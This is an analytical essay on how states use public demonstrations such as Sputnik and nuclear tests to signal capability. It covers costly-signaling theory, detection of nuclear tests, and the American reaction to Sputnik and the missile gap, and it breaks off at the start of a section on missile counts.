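# Sputnik, nuclear tests and other public demonstrations as signals of technological capability

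## How a public demonstration can prove what a statement cannot

In a public demonstration of technological capability, a state or company shows what it can do by doing it where others can watch. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit in October 1957. India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. In March 2016 Google's AI company DeepMind entered its program AlphaGo in a match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and the program won. The Soviet Union, India and DeepMind could each have issued an announcement instead, at a small fraction of the cost and with no risk of failing in front of an audience.

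A government gains about as much from its rivals believing it has a working long-range missile whether or not it has one. Governments with and without the missile will therefore make the same claim, and a rival who hears it learns very little. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, meaning that it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. People do sometimes act on it. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) cites earlier experimental games in which a threat that cost its sender nothing still deterred 51 per cent of online players and 56 per cent of laboratory players. But a defence ministry deciding what to build for the next ten years would want firmer evidence than a statement.

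### The costly signal

The economist Michael Spence worked out one answer for the job market in 1973. Employers cannot see how able an applicant is, and every applicant claims to be able. Spence assumed for the sake of argument that a degree teaches nothing useful at work. Employers can still treat it as evidence of ability if it is so much harder for weak students to earn than for strong ones that the weak students decide it isn't worth the trouble.

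Two years later the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed something similar for animals. He argued that peahens trust a peacock's tail because it is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry and survive. He called this the handicap principle. *Deterrence and the Handicap Principle* (Rabinowitz, 2010) recounts how slowly biologists accepted it. John Maynard Smith said his simple model disproved the principle, and other critics called the principle flatly wrong. Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen modelled the display as a game between sender and receiver. He proved that honest, burdensome display could be an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rival strategy can displace once most of a population follows it. Maynard Smith then accepted the idea, but added a qualification that matters for international politics. Signals have to burden the sender where the two sides' interests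 conflict, but needn't where those interests align. Enemies therefore usually can't take each other's word, though close allies may be able to.

The condition for a convincing demonstration fits on one line. Let B be what an actor gains if others believe that it has the capability, c the cost of the demonstration to an actor that really has it, and f the cost of faking it for an actor that does not. The demonstration separates the capable from the incapable when

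c ≤ B < f

Suppose B is 10, c is 6 and f is 15, all in the same unit. A capable actor gains 4 (B − c) from a demonstration. A bluffer would lose 5 (B − f), so it does not stage one, and anyone who sees a demonstration can conclude that the capability is real. If faking becomes easier and f falls to 8, a bluffer gains 2, and observers can no longer be sure that the capability is real.

A demonstration is informative because it costs a bluffer more than an honest actor. If it cost every actor 6, every actor with 10 to gain would stage it and the audience would learn nothing. Whether the difference in cost is large enough depends on the stakes. If B is 20, a bluffer gains even when faking costs 15, so a display that is convincing in a minor dispute may not be convincing when much more is at stake.

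### How far a demonstration should move a rival's beliefs

The inequality simplifies real cases. A capable actor may fail its test or prefer secrecy, and an incapable one may find a way to fake the demonstration. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, accounts for these possibilities.

Suppose a rival initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a country has some capability. A capable country would stage a demonstration 80 per cent of the time, while an incapable one could stage something that looks the same only 2 per cent of the time. The chance of a genuine demonstration is then 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the chance of a fake is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. After seeing a demonstration, the rival should put the probability of the capability at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.014), or about 0.94. If an incapable country could fake a demonstration 40 per cent of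 the time, the chance of a fake rises to 0.28 and the probability of the capability falls to 0.24 / 0.52, or about 0.46. The two results differ only because of how easily a country without the capability could have produced the same event, which is why so much of the argument after a real demonstration is about that.

The same arithmetic applies to bluffers who respond to incentives. In the example where B is 10 and faking costs 8, if the gain shrinks in proportion to the audience's doubt, an audience that is 80 per cent sure is worth 8, and bluffing breaks even. If capable actors always demonstrate and the starting belief is again 0.3, belief after a demonstration falls to 0.8 when about 11 per cent of incapable actors fake. The demonstration still raises belief from 0.3 to 0.8, so it remains informative, though less conclusive than one that nobody can fake.

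The absence of a demonstration is also evidence. On the first set of numbers, a rival who waits for a demonstration and sees none should cut its estimate from 30 per cent to about 8. That holds only if a capable country would probably have demonstrated its capability. Rabinowitz gives a counterexample in Israel, which is widely thought to have a nuclear deterrent although it has never admitted to an arsenal or openly tested a weapon. (A satellite recorded a suspicious double flash over the Indian Ocean in 1979, and experts still dispute what it was.) Nobody expects Israel to test, so observers learn almost nothing when it doesn't.

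### Difficulty, penalties and detection

In practice, f is often large because of physics. No country can put an object into orbit without a rocket that reaches orbital speed, however much money or nerve it has. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this sort of evidence an index, meaning that it is tied so closely to the capability that an actor can hardly fake it. It doesn't much matter whether such a demonstration was expensive. A rich country that can easily afford to launch a satellite proves as much about its rocket as a poor one that nearly bankrupts itself.

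An index proves only what it is tied to, but audiences tend to read more into what they see. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet designers during the Cold War crowded missiles, guns and antennae onto the upper decks of their warships, while American designers put missiles in silos inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked invincible and the American ones dull, although the American technology was far superior. A deck full of launchers shows that a navy owns launchers, but it doesn't show how the ship would fight, which even specialists have trouble judging in peacetime.

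Rabinowitz instead attributes the credibility of nuclear tests to the punishment they bring. In the early Cold War, testing was legitimate and prestigious, and the United States alone carried out 433 tests between 1960 and 1969. A treaty of 1963 then banned tests everywhere except underground, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a comprehensive test ban by 158 votes out of 185 members. When Rabinowitz wrote, only India, Pakistan and North Korea had tested since then, and all three had expected condemnation and sanctions. In her account, their willingness to accept these consequences made their deterrence (the discouraging of attack by the threat of a response) more believable than the same explosion would have made it in 1960.

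Rabinowitz supports this by noting that specialists generally accept that a country can build a first-generation bomb and be confident in it without a test, so the decision to test, and especially the timing, must owe a good deal to politics. That seems right, but sanctions show only that a government will put up with hardship to get what it wants. A government with no bomb can bring sanctions on itself too, for instance by throwing out nuclear inspectors. The explosion is what proves that the device works. Since the explosion and the punishment came together in all three of her cases, the cases cannot show how much each contributed. The size of the penalty is also open to question, because Washington had lifted its last sanctions on India and Pakistan by late 2001, and Rabinowitz herself reports that Pakistan expected commercial pressure to soften such measures quickly.

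A test can persuade other states, or bring a penalty on the state that conducts it, only if outsiders detect it. After the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, the United States found radioactive traces of the explosion. From the 1960s, satellites and seismometer networks made monitoring much more reliable. By May 1998, American analysts could confirm that India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons, but the data pointed to smaller explosions than either government claimed.

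### Estimating a nuclear explosion from far away

Seismometers thousands of kilometres away record the waves from an underground explosion. Analysts locate the explosion from the waves' arrival times at several stations. They can usually tell it from an earthquake because an explosion pushes outward in all directions, whereas an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves.

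The strength of the waves gives an estimate of the yield, the energy of the explosion, which specialists express in kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. The usual measure is body-wave magnitude, which describes waves that pass through the earth's interior. For explosions in hard rock a commonly used formula is

magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a reading of 5.2, subtracting 4.45 gives 0.75, and dividing that by 0.75 gives 1, so the yield is 10¹, or 10 kilotons. An explosion of 150 kilotons, the limit the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1974 for underground tests, would register at about 6.1.

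These constants are approximate. Dry, porous rock absorbs more of the energy than granite does, and an explosion in a large cavity shakes the ground less, so the same magnitude can correspond to quite different yields at different sites. Because magnitude depends on the logarithm of the yield, a small error in magnitude also produces a large error in the estimated yield. If the true magnitude in the example were 5.0, the yield would be about 5.4 kilotons, and at 5.4 it would be about 18.5, so an error of 0.2 nearly doubles or halves the answer. Seismic readings are very good evidence that a large explosion took place but a much less reliable measure of its size.

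Seismic data alone can't prove that a small explosion was nuclear, since a large enough pile of conventional explosives also shakes the ground. To confirm that it was nuclear, analysts need radioactive material that has leaked into the air. In October 2006, American intelligence used air samples to confirm that North Korea's first test, a very weak one, was nuclear, as Pyongyang had claimed.

### Ability and willingness

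A rival watching a demonstration wants to know whether the actor can do something and whether it would. The second question is about resolve, the willingness to make sacrifices or fight for a goal. According to *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), deterrence requires both ability and willingness, but scholars and policymakers have given much more thought to willingness. Holmes cites Henry Kissinger's formula, in which deterrence is capability multiplied by will multiplied by the opponent's belief in both. If any factor is zero, deterrence is zero, so an excellent weapon does not deter an enemy who doubts that it works or that anyone would fire it.

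Most of the theory of costly signals in international relations deals with resolve. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a state can make a threat believable. It can sink costs, by spending money or effort it can't recover, or it can tie its hands, by making it harmful to back down later. For example, a leader who publicly promises to defend an ally suffers a penalty only if someone attacks the ally and the leader does nothing.

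Quek observed that these two mechanisms differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on its later actions, so two more combinations are possible. The sender incurs installment costs later, whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a nuclear base in an allied country. It incurs reducible costs up front but can offset them by carrying out its threat. Bomb shelters, for example, are a waste in peacetime, but they make war less damaging for the country that built them, which makes its threat to fight easier to believe.

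To test the four types of cost, Quek recruited 1,707 American adults online in December 2017. Each read about a Country X that threatens war unless a Country Z withdraws from a disputed territory. Quek described the threat as carrying one of the four types and set the size of the cost at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

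| Mechanism in Quek | When the sender pays | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, with no way to recover the cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, only if it backs down | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers the cost if it carries out the threat | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

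With sunk costs and tied hands, a low cost persuaded people no more than no cost did, and only a high cost made a clear difference. Fearon had suspected something similar, because a half-hearted signal may suggest that the sender is half-hearted too. Installment costs had the least effect, and even the highest did not raise ratings by a statistically significant amount over no cost. Reducible costs raised ratings at both steps, from none to low and from low to high.

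Comparisons down the columns are less reliable than comparisons along the rows. Ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45 even at zero cost, which suggests that the wording itself swayed people. The participants were also members of the public judging an abstract number, not intelligence analysts looking at a missile. Still, the scheme helps classify the costs of a real demonstration. The money spent on a nuclear test is a sunk cost. Sanctions come afterwards, whether or not anyone challenges the tester, so they are closer to installment costs, the type that Quek's participants discounted most. If governments think the same way, Rabinowitz's penalties may persuade less than their size suggests.

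A single act can also show both ability and willingness, which makes it hard to tell which one made it persuasive. Post and Sechser, in *Hand-Tying through Military Signals in Crisis Bargaining*, describe a dispute of this kind over military mobilizations. Some theorists hold that a visible mobilization strengthens a threat because the leader would be embarrassed to retreat. Others hold that it does so because putting more soldiers at the border shifts the balance of power.

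### A test of costly signals that found no effect

Evidence from actual disputes supports the theory less than the experiments do. In the conference paper *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, Fuhrmann (2015) studied countries that had at least one plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing plutonium and could therefore have moved towards a bomb. Such plants can also make reactor fuel, so other governments had to guess their purpose. Fuhrmann identified three costly signals that should have helped them: a leader's public pledge to build nuclear weapons, ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and heavy investment in nuclear power. He then checked, for each year from 1945 to 2000, whether neighbours and major powers had started military disputes with these countries.

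In simple comparisons, the signals were linked to disputes as the theory predicts. Countries whose leaders had promised a bomb were about twice as likely to become targets. The risk was about 40 per cent lower for treaty members and nearly 30 per cent lower for countries that had invested heavily in nuclear power. But once Fuhrmann controlled for relative power, distance, trade, alliances, past conflict and similar factors, none of the three signals had a statistically significant link with disputes. Having a former rebel as leader was significantly linked with more disputes, apparently because other governments expected trouble from such leaders whatever they signalled.

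The result is a reason not to assume that a signal works because it is costly. But Fuhrmann measured disputes and only inferred beliefs from them. The belief that a country wants a bomb could tempt some rivals to strike early and make others more careful, so a null result may hide two effects that cancel out.

Fuhrmann's study bears very little on demonstrations of capability, because all three signals concern what a country intends to do with plants whose existence nobody disputes. Fuhrmann also dropped countries from the data once they had openly tested a weapon, because nobody could then be uncertain about their intentions. Fuhrmann therefore assumes that a nuclear test settles the matter, and examines what happens when governments have only weaker evidence.

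### When capability needs showing, and what it costs to show it

*Signals of strength* (Montgomery, 2019) argues that military strength is often hard to gauge from outside, and that when it is, a state may have to demonstrate a capability before an enemy fears it or an ally relies on it. According to the paper, scholars have mostly assumed that states hide or play down their strength, advertise it only for prestige, or use displays to communicate resolve. The need for demonstration should be greatest for new technology, which has no record in war, whereas older technology builds up a record even if its owner does not want one. An essay in War on the Rocks in September 2021 warned that the American withdrawal from Afghanistan could damage perceptions of American military effectiveness, because observers use past operations to judge future ones.

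A demonstration also gives the people it is meant to impress information they may use to defend themselves. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but keeps it secret, so it deters no one. Announcing that machine would not have made it less effective, but announcing many modern capabilities would. For example, a method of disabling an enemy's missiles through a software flaw is useless once the enemy finds and repairs the flaw. An owner who keeps such a method secret gets no deterrence, one who only claims to have it is not believed, and one who proves the claim may lose the weapon.

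In a longer treatment, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) argue that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the adversary can counter it. The earlier essay gives an example of each extreme. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet command of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses the programme exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio traffic. The United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces were unlikely to overhaul their communications quickly.

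The United States first hid, and later began to reveal, its ability to track Soviet ballistic missile submarines, as Long recounts in the International Security podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In the 1960s it guarded this ability closely because it had no comparable source of warning and expected the Soviet navy to adapt if it found out. A spy ring under John Walker, an American sailor, gave the secret away. The Soviet Union then built longer-range missiles and kept its submarines nearer home, where it could protect them, and the United States needed years to regain some of what it had lost. By the 1980s American admirals were discussing their tracking ability in open testimony to Congress. They had concluded that Soviet industry would struggle to build quiet submarines even with full knowledge of the problem, and they wanted Moscow to see how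 expensive the competition would be.

Long judges that this was fairly effective, although part of his evidence comes from interviews with former American officials, who had reason to think so. Testimony is a statement and should prove little on its own, but it probably carried weight because Soviet leaders already knew from Walker's material that the Americans had done it before.

A state can sometimes escape the dilemma by showing the effect and hiding the method. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting Soviet intelligence learn that the technology worked while feeding it false details about how. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. Much of Green and Long's account depends on allegation and on the recollections of one of the campaign's architects. Holmes similarly says that a navy can let others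 see that it can hit ships at a certain range without publishing the missile's specifications. Satellites and nuclear tests suit this approach because outsiders can measure an orbit or a tremor without seeing the blueprints. What outsiders learn may still help them. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk of a technology spreading to other countries.

Analysts also disagree about when to reveal a new capability. A study from the CSIS Futures Lab, part of a Washington research institute, carried by The Republic of Agora (2024), finds three uses for doing so during a crisis. It can replace direct military pressure, restrain a rival inclined to take risks, or make up for setbacks on a distant battlefield. Long is more doubtful, because a rival that backs down can spend two years repairing the weaknesses it has just discovered and then reopen the dispute, unless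 the winner has made its gains lasting in the meantime. He sees more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime, when the aim is to influence what the rival decides to build.

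## Sputnik, October 1957

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik, Russian for "travelling companion", was a polished metal sphere 58 centimetres across that weighed 83.6 kilograms and held little more than batteries and a radio transmitter. It went up on a modified R-7, a rocket that Soviet engineers had designed as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The satellite circled the earth every 96 minutes, between about 215 and 939 kilometres up, and beeped for three weeks until its batteries ran down. It burned up in the atmosphere on 4 January 1958.

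The Soviet government had first approved a scientific satellite of at least a tonne for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. By the end of 1956 the instruments were late and the R-7's engines were slightly less efficient than planned. The United States had announced that it would launch a satellite in the same period, and the R-7's designers feared that the Americans would launch first. They proposed a simple sphere that they could build quickly, and the government agreed in February 1957.

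### What outsiders could check

Sputnik passed over almost every inhabited part of the earth, and radio amateurs could easily pick up its signal. The American network NBC broadcast the beeps that night, as Dickson recounts in *A Blow to the Nation*. Astronomers at the University of Illinois built a receiver within hours and worked out the orbit in less than two days. British radar at Jodrell Bank found the rocket stage that had entered orbit with the satellite. None of these observers needed Soviet help. People on different continents heard the source pass at the times that a single orbit predicts, which a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft could not have faked, so Sputnik was an index in Jervis's sense.

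The Soviet Union's previous claim had been much harder to check. On 26 August the Soviet news agency TASS announced the successful flight of an ICBM. Three days later a congressional subcommittee asked the CIA about it, and the agency's deputy director could neither confirm nor deny it. Eisenhower (1957) was still non-committal on 9 October in *The President's News Conference*. He noted that the Soviets said the missile had landed in the target area, but "you can make target areas the size you please". He accepted that the satellite proved they had a very powerful rocket. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of a book on Eisenhower's presidency, quotes an interview in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, drew the same contrast. He said that some American statesmen had not believed the missile announcement, but now only the technically ignorant could doubt it.

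Tracking could not directly confirm the satellite's weight, because a heavy object and a light one can follow the same orbit. In the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) for 10 October, Eisenhower passes on a senior Soviet academician's remark that someone had misplaced a decimal point. At a tenth of the stated weight, Sputnik would have been slightly lighter than the 9.8-kilogram satellite the Americans were planning. The council was not inclined to doubt the higher figure, which was correct.

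### How much Sputnik proved about a missile

An object in a low orbit travels at about 7.9 kilometres a second. A warhead can be slower, because it only has to fly part of the way round the earth. If air resistance is ignored, the lowest speed that will carry it to its target is

speed = 7.9 × √(2s / (1 + s)) kilometres a second

where s is the sine of half the angle between the launch site and the target, measured at the earth's centre. For a target 8,000 kilometres away that angle is about 72 degrees, s is about 0.59, and the speed comes to 6.8 kilometres a second. A rocket that can orbit a satellite can therefore throw at least the same weight from one continent to another, and somewhat more if it trades the spare speed for payload.

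The first satellite weighed 84 kilograms, far less than an early hydrogen bomb, so it left some doubt about whether Soviet rockets could lift one. Sputnik 2, launched on 3 November with a dog named Laika aboard, carried 508 kilograms. According to *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, that required at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles.

Neither Sputnik launch was evidence that a warhead could survive re-entry or hit a city, because a satellite does not have to come down intact or land in a particular place. Soviet engineers had not yet solved the problem of re-entry. The R-7 flights of 21 August and 7 September had both covered the distance, but each time the dummy warhead broke up on its way down. The warhead needed a redesign, and Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, persuaded the authorities to let him use the next rockets for satellites in the meantime. Sputnik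 1, which convinced many people that the Soviet Union had a working missile, was launched during this delay.

Outsiders also knew little about the R-7's reliability. Two of its first four flights had crashed. Moscow had not announced those failures, and it announced Sputnik only after the satellite had orbited the earth twice. Nor could outsiders tell from one or two launches how many missiles the Soviet Union had or could build.

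Many people took Sputnik as proof of a finished weapon. According to NASA's history of its own origins, Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said there was no longer any doubt that the Soviet Union had "the ultimate weapon". Khrushchev similarly argued that if the United States had an ICBM, it would already have launched a satellite. He was right that there was no American ICBM, but his reasoning was poor, because the United States had deliberately kept its satellite off its military rockets.

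### The warnings that Washington received

The launch did not surprise the American government. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to the head of the CIA, advised that the United States and the Soviet Union were about equally able to orbit a small satellite within three years. He wanted the United States to go first for the sake of prestige. In April 1955 he complained that the Pentagon's progress towards a decision was "little better than glacial". That May, Nelson Rockefeller, then an adviser to Eisenhower, called the satellite effort "a race that we cannot afford to lose". NSC 5520, the policy paper that started the American satellite programme the same month, forecast considerable prestige and psychological benefits for the first country to succeed.

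US intelligence agencies forecast Soviet progress well. In December 1955 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, said that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. The next estimate, in March 1957, said it could do so that year and predicted that it would make a major effort to be first. In May, Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told Eisenhower about activity at Tyuratam, the Soviet test range in Kazakhstan that American U-2 spy planes had photographed.

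The CIA says that its scientific office reported in June 1957 that a launch was imminent, but the agency's papers from that summer show less certainty about the date. On 5 July Dulles wrote to the Pentagon that the information on timing was "very sketchy". On 30 September the agency circulated a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still being tested.

Eloise Page, who gathered scientific intelligence for the CIA, recalled years later that by May her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. She urged the official in charge of missile intelligence to tell policymakers. He refused because the information came from the Soviets, and he didn't believe anything they said in public. She bet him a case of champagne and won. The earliest report now available with a similar date is from July, so she may have misremembered the month. Her story still shows how an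 analyst who discounts unverified public claims can dismiss a true one.

### Why Eisenhower accepted coming second

In 1955 the administration had to choose a rocket to launch a satellite. The Army proposed one based on its existing Redstone missile. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed Vanguard, which had two stages still in development and would not be ready before 1958, a year after the Army's rocket. Officials chose Vanguard because it would carry better instruments, would not divert effort from military missiles, and would let the United States share its results without revealing military secrets. Vanguard's cost rose from $22 million to $66 million and then to $110 million. Eisenhower said at his news conference that nobody had asked for "one nickel" to speed it up.

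The US Army could have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union did. On 20 September 1956 its Jupiter-C rocket reached an altitude of 682 miles and travelled 3,350 miles. Its designer, Wernher von Braun, had been warned beforehand not to slip a satellite into the nose cone. Four days after Sputnik, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower that a Redstone could have orbited a satellite "a year or more ago".

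Eisenhower also wanted satellites to be able to pass freely over other countries. The U-2 flights violated Soviet airspace, and he admitted that he would treat similar flights over the United States as an act of war. Satellites could replace the U-2 if governments came to accept them overhead, and a scientific satellite was a harmless way to set the precedent. Sputnik set that precedent first, and on 10 October Quarles told the National Security Council that it had crossed practically every nation on earth without a protest. He and Eisenhower had already discussed reconnaissance satellites. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) describes a proposal to Eisenhower the following February for a satellite that would take photographs and return the film in a capsule.

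The cautious choice of rocket and a low opinion of the propaganda value are enough to explain the American delay. In May 1956 Eisenhower told the council that he had never been especially enthusiastic about the satellite programme, but that the United States could not now back out. The documents show that setting a precedent was one aim of the programme and that officials were pleased when the Soviet Union set it, but they don't show that Eisenhower let the Soviet Union win on purpose.

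### How Soviet publicity grew

The first Soviet announcement was fairly restrained. Nebraska Studies reproduces the text that Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, printed on 5 October, which is mostly about research institutes, the Geophysical Year and the rocket. Within a week, Dulles told the National Security Council that Khrushchev had "moved all his propaganda guns into place". Soviet publicists now presented the satellite together with the ICBM test and a recent hydrogen bomb test. They had claimed from the start that Soviet science proved the merits of communism, but the volume of propaganda and its military emphasis had grown.

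American alarm gave Pravda more material. Its New York correspondent wrote that some senators were "showing signs of hysteria", according to The Globalist's *America and Sputnik Losing Face*. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* credits the outcry in the American press with convincing the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2. That is only partly right, because Moscow had already approved two simple satellites in February. The outcry may well explain why engineers built Sputnik 2 in a hurry, by combining the second sphere with a dog capsule from an earlier series of rocket flights.

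### Was there a mass panic?

Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He knew from U-2 photographs that the Soviet Union was no more than a few months ahead in ICBMs and had not prepared to deploy any, but he couldn't say so without exposing the aircraft. Dulles advised him to reveal it anyway, and he refused. He therefore faced the problem that Green and Long describe, because his reassurance would have been convincing only if he had revealed its source. At the same news conference, though, he said he wished the country were further ahead in missiles.

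Democrats in Congress saw a political opportunity. Senator Stuart Symington blamed budget cuts for what he called growing communist superiority, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, opened hearings on 25 November. Both were possible candidates for president in 1960. Senator Richard Russell told a journalist that the CIA had kept senior members of Congress fully informed, so he had less reason to be surprised. Life magazine ran an article called "The Case for Being Panicky", while the Milwaukee Sentinel reported the launch in a short item on page three.

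Most of the polling evidence comes from *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), which records a meeting where the social psychologist Donald Michael summarized surveys of the American public.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, six months before the launch | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Gallup | About half were surprised by Sputnik |
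| Gallup, in Washington and Chicago | 50 per cent saw a blow to American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance |
| Minneapolis Star and Tribune, in Minnesota | 65 per cent thought the United States could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation | 13 per cent thought the country dangerously behind, 36 per cent behind but able to catch up, and 46 per cent at least level |

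Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where officials based their view of the public on newspapers. The historian Yanek Mieczkowski agrees that most Americans did not panic, and blames politicians and journalists for the crisis.

American Heritage reports a Gallup finding that half of Americans believed the Soviet Union led in missiles and long-distance rockets. The Opinion Research Corporation found a similar share, with 49 per cent conceding a Soviet lead, including the 13 per cent who thought it dangerous. Eisenhower's approval rating fell from 79 per cent in January 1957 to 57 per cent in November, but the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock, Arkansas, and a weak economy account for some of the fall.

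The polls are strong evidence against mass panic, but they do not show that the public had weighed the danger and found it small. In Baltimore only about 17 per cent of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and weeks of news coverage barely changed that. The Minnesotans who expected an American satellite within 30 days were wrong, as it took 119 days. Samuel Lubell, who interviewed people in New Jersey, thought their apparent unconcern hid misgivings.

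### Opinion abroad

Foreign opinion probably shifted more than American opinion. *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), an informal assessment of 17 October by the U.S. Information Agency, the government's publicity service, found that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that Soviet propaganda had become much more credible. Allies worried about the military balance, and American "near-hysteria" made them worry more. If the polls are right, most Americans were not hysterical, but foreigners were watching Congress and the newspapers. Gallup found that American prestige had fallen in six of the seven foreign cities it surveyed.

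The State Department told the National Security Council that most allies had reacted firmly, though even the best of them wanted assurance that the United States had not fallen behind. Neutral countries were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, thought diplomats at the United Nations were already calming down, because each side could still destroy the other.

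Sputnik had a lasting effect on views of the Soviet Union. The U.S. Information Agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) describes a "revolutionary revision" of estimates of Soviet power. Before Sputnik, people in most countries had thought the Soviet Union was a long way from challenging American technology. By July 1959, after the United States had launched several satellites, most saw a close contest. Western Europeans still trusted American technology in general but put the Soviet Union ahead in space, while Indians seemed convinced that it was now the world's scientific leader. In Turkey, the press claimed that the United States had caught up, but a majority of students surveyed at Ankara University disagreed. The agency suspected that countries dependent on American protection were reassuring themselves. Its summary gives no percentages, so it is better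 evidence of the direction of the change in opinion than of its size.

### The American response

Eisenhower told the National Security Council on 10 October that the country had a good plan and would stick to it. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, warned against a race to do everything before the Russians. Arthur Larson, head of the Information Agency, asked whether the United States should try to be first at the next major feat, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that it could not try to outdo the Russians in every field.

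Eisenhower had already begun to hedge. On 8 October he asked the outgoing defense secretary, Charles Wilson, to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C to carry a satellite, but the order did not reach von Braun's team until 8 November, five days after Sputnik 2. On 7 November he announced that James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would be his science adviser and that a single director would oversee all missile programmes.

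The first American attempt to launch a satellite made matters worse. Vanguard's engineers had been preparing a test of their three-stage rocket since before Sputnik, and they held it on 6 December in front of the press. The rocket rose a few feet and exploded. Newspapers called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* concluded that Soviet successes and well-publicized American failures had led other countries to examine American power and guarantees closely. The R-7's failures earlier in the year had done no such damage because the Soviet Union had not invited observers.

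The Army's rocket put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958, twelve weeks after the order arrived. Vanguard finally succeeded on 17 March, launching a three-and-a-half-pound satellite that is still in orbit.

Military spending rose by about $2 billion. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* attributes the increase to Sputnik, Democratic claims of a missile gap, and the Gaither Report, which called for $3–5 billion more a year. Eisenhower had appointed the Gaither Committee in April 1957 to study bomb shelters, but its report was much broader and more alarming, and it happened to arrive a month after the launch. American missile spending had already risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957.

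In February 1958 Eisenhower authorized the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now called DARPA), a Defense Department office for developing new technology. On 29 July he signed the law creating NASA, a civilian space agency, which opened in October. Both agencies were responses to Sputnik, although NASA grew out of an existing body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics.

Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, a four-year programme of federal money for education, within a year of the launch, but its origins were earlier. Disputes over desegregation had held up Eisenhower's plans to pay for new classrooms. Marion Folsom, his secretary of health, education and welfare, later recalled that the two of them decided before Sputnik to promote mathematics and science teaching instead. By the time Folsom brought the plan to the cabinet, Sputnik was in orbit, and Eisenhower's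 main worry was that Congress would spend too much. He sent the proposal to Congress on 27 January 1958. Congress also gave the National Science Foundation $134 million for 1959, almost $100 million more than the year before.

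## Soviet missile claims and the missile gap, 1957–1961

Sputnik showed how powerful the Soviet rocket was but not how many rockets the Soviet Union had, and Khrushchev soon began making claims about the number. On 5 February 1959 he announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". Air & Space Forces Magazine also quotes his boast that the country was turning out missiles "like sausages".

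The Soviet Union had four operational ICBM launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA history *Closing the Missile Gap*, by Parkinson and Potter. Many Americans at the time believed in a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs that existed already or soon would. John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned of it in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, and expected the most dangerous years to be 1960 to 1964.

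*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965), a study for the RAND Corporation, describes a Soviet attempt to deceive the West for political advantage. It compares what Soviet leaders threatened to do with what they could do. The difference was much smaller for threats against Europe than for threats against America, because the bluff concerned intercontinental missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries.

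### Why a launch cannot show the size of a force

A country with four missiles and a country with four hundred can both launch one, so by Bayes' rule a launch does not change the odds that a country has four hundred missiles rather than four.

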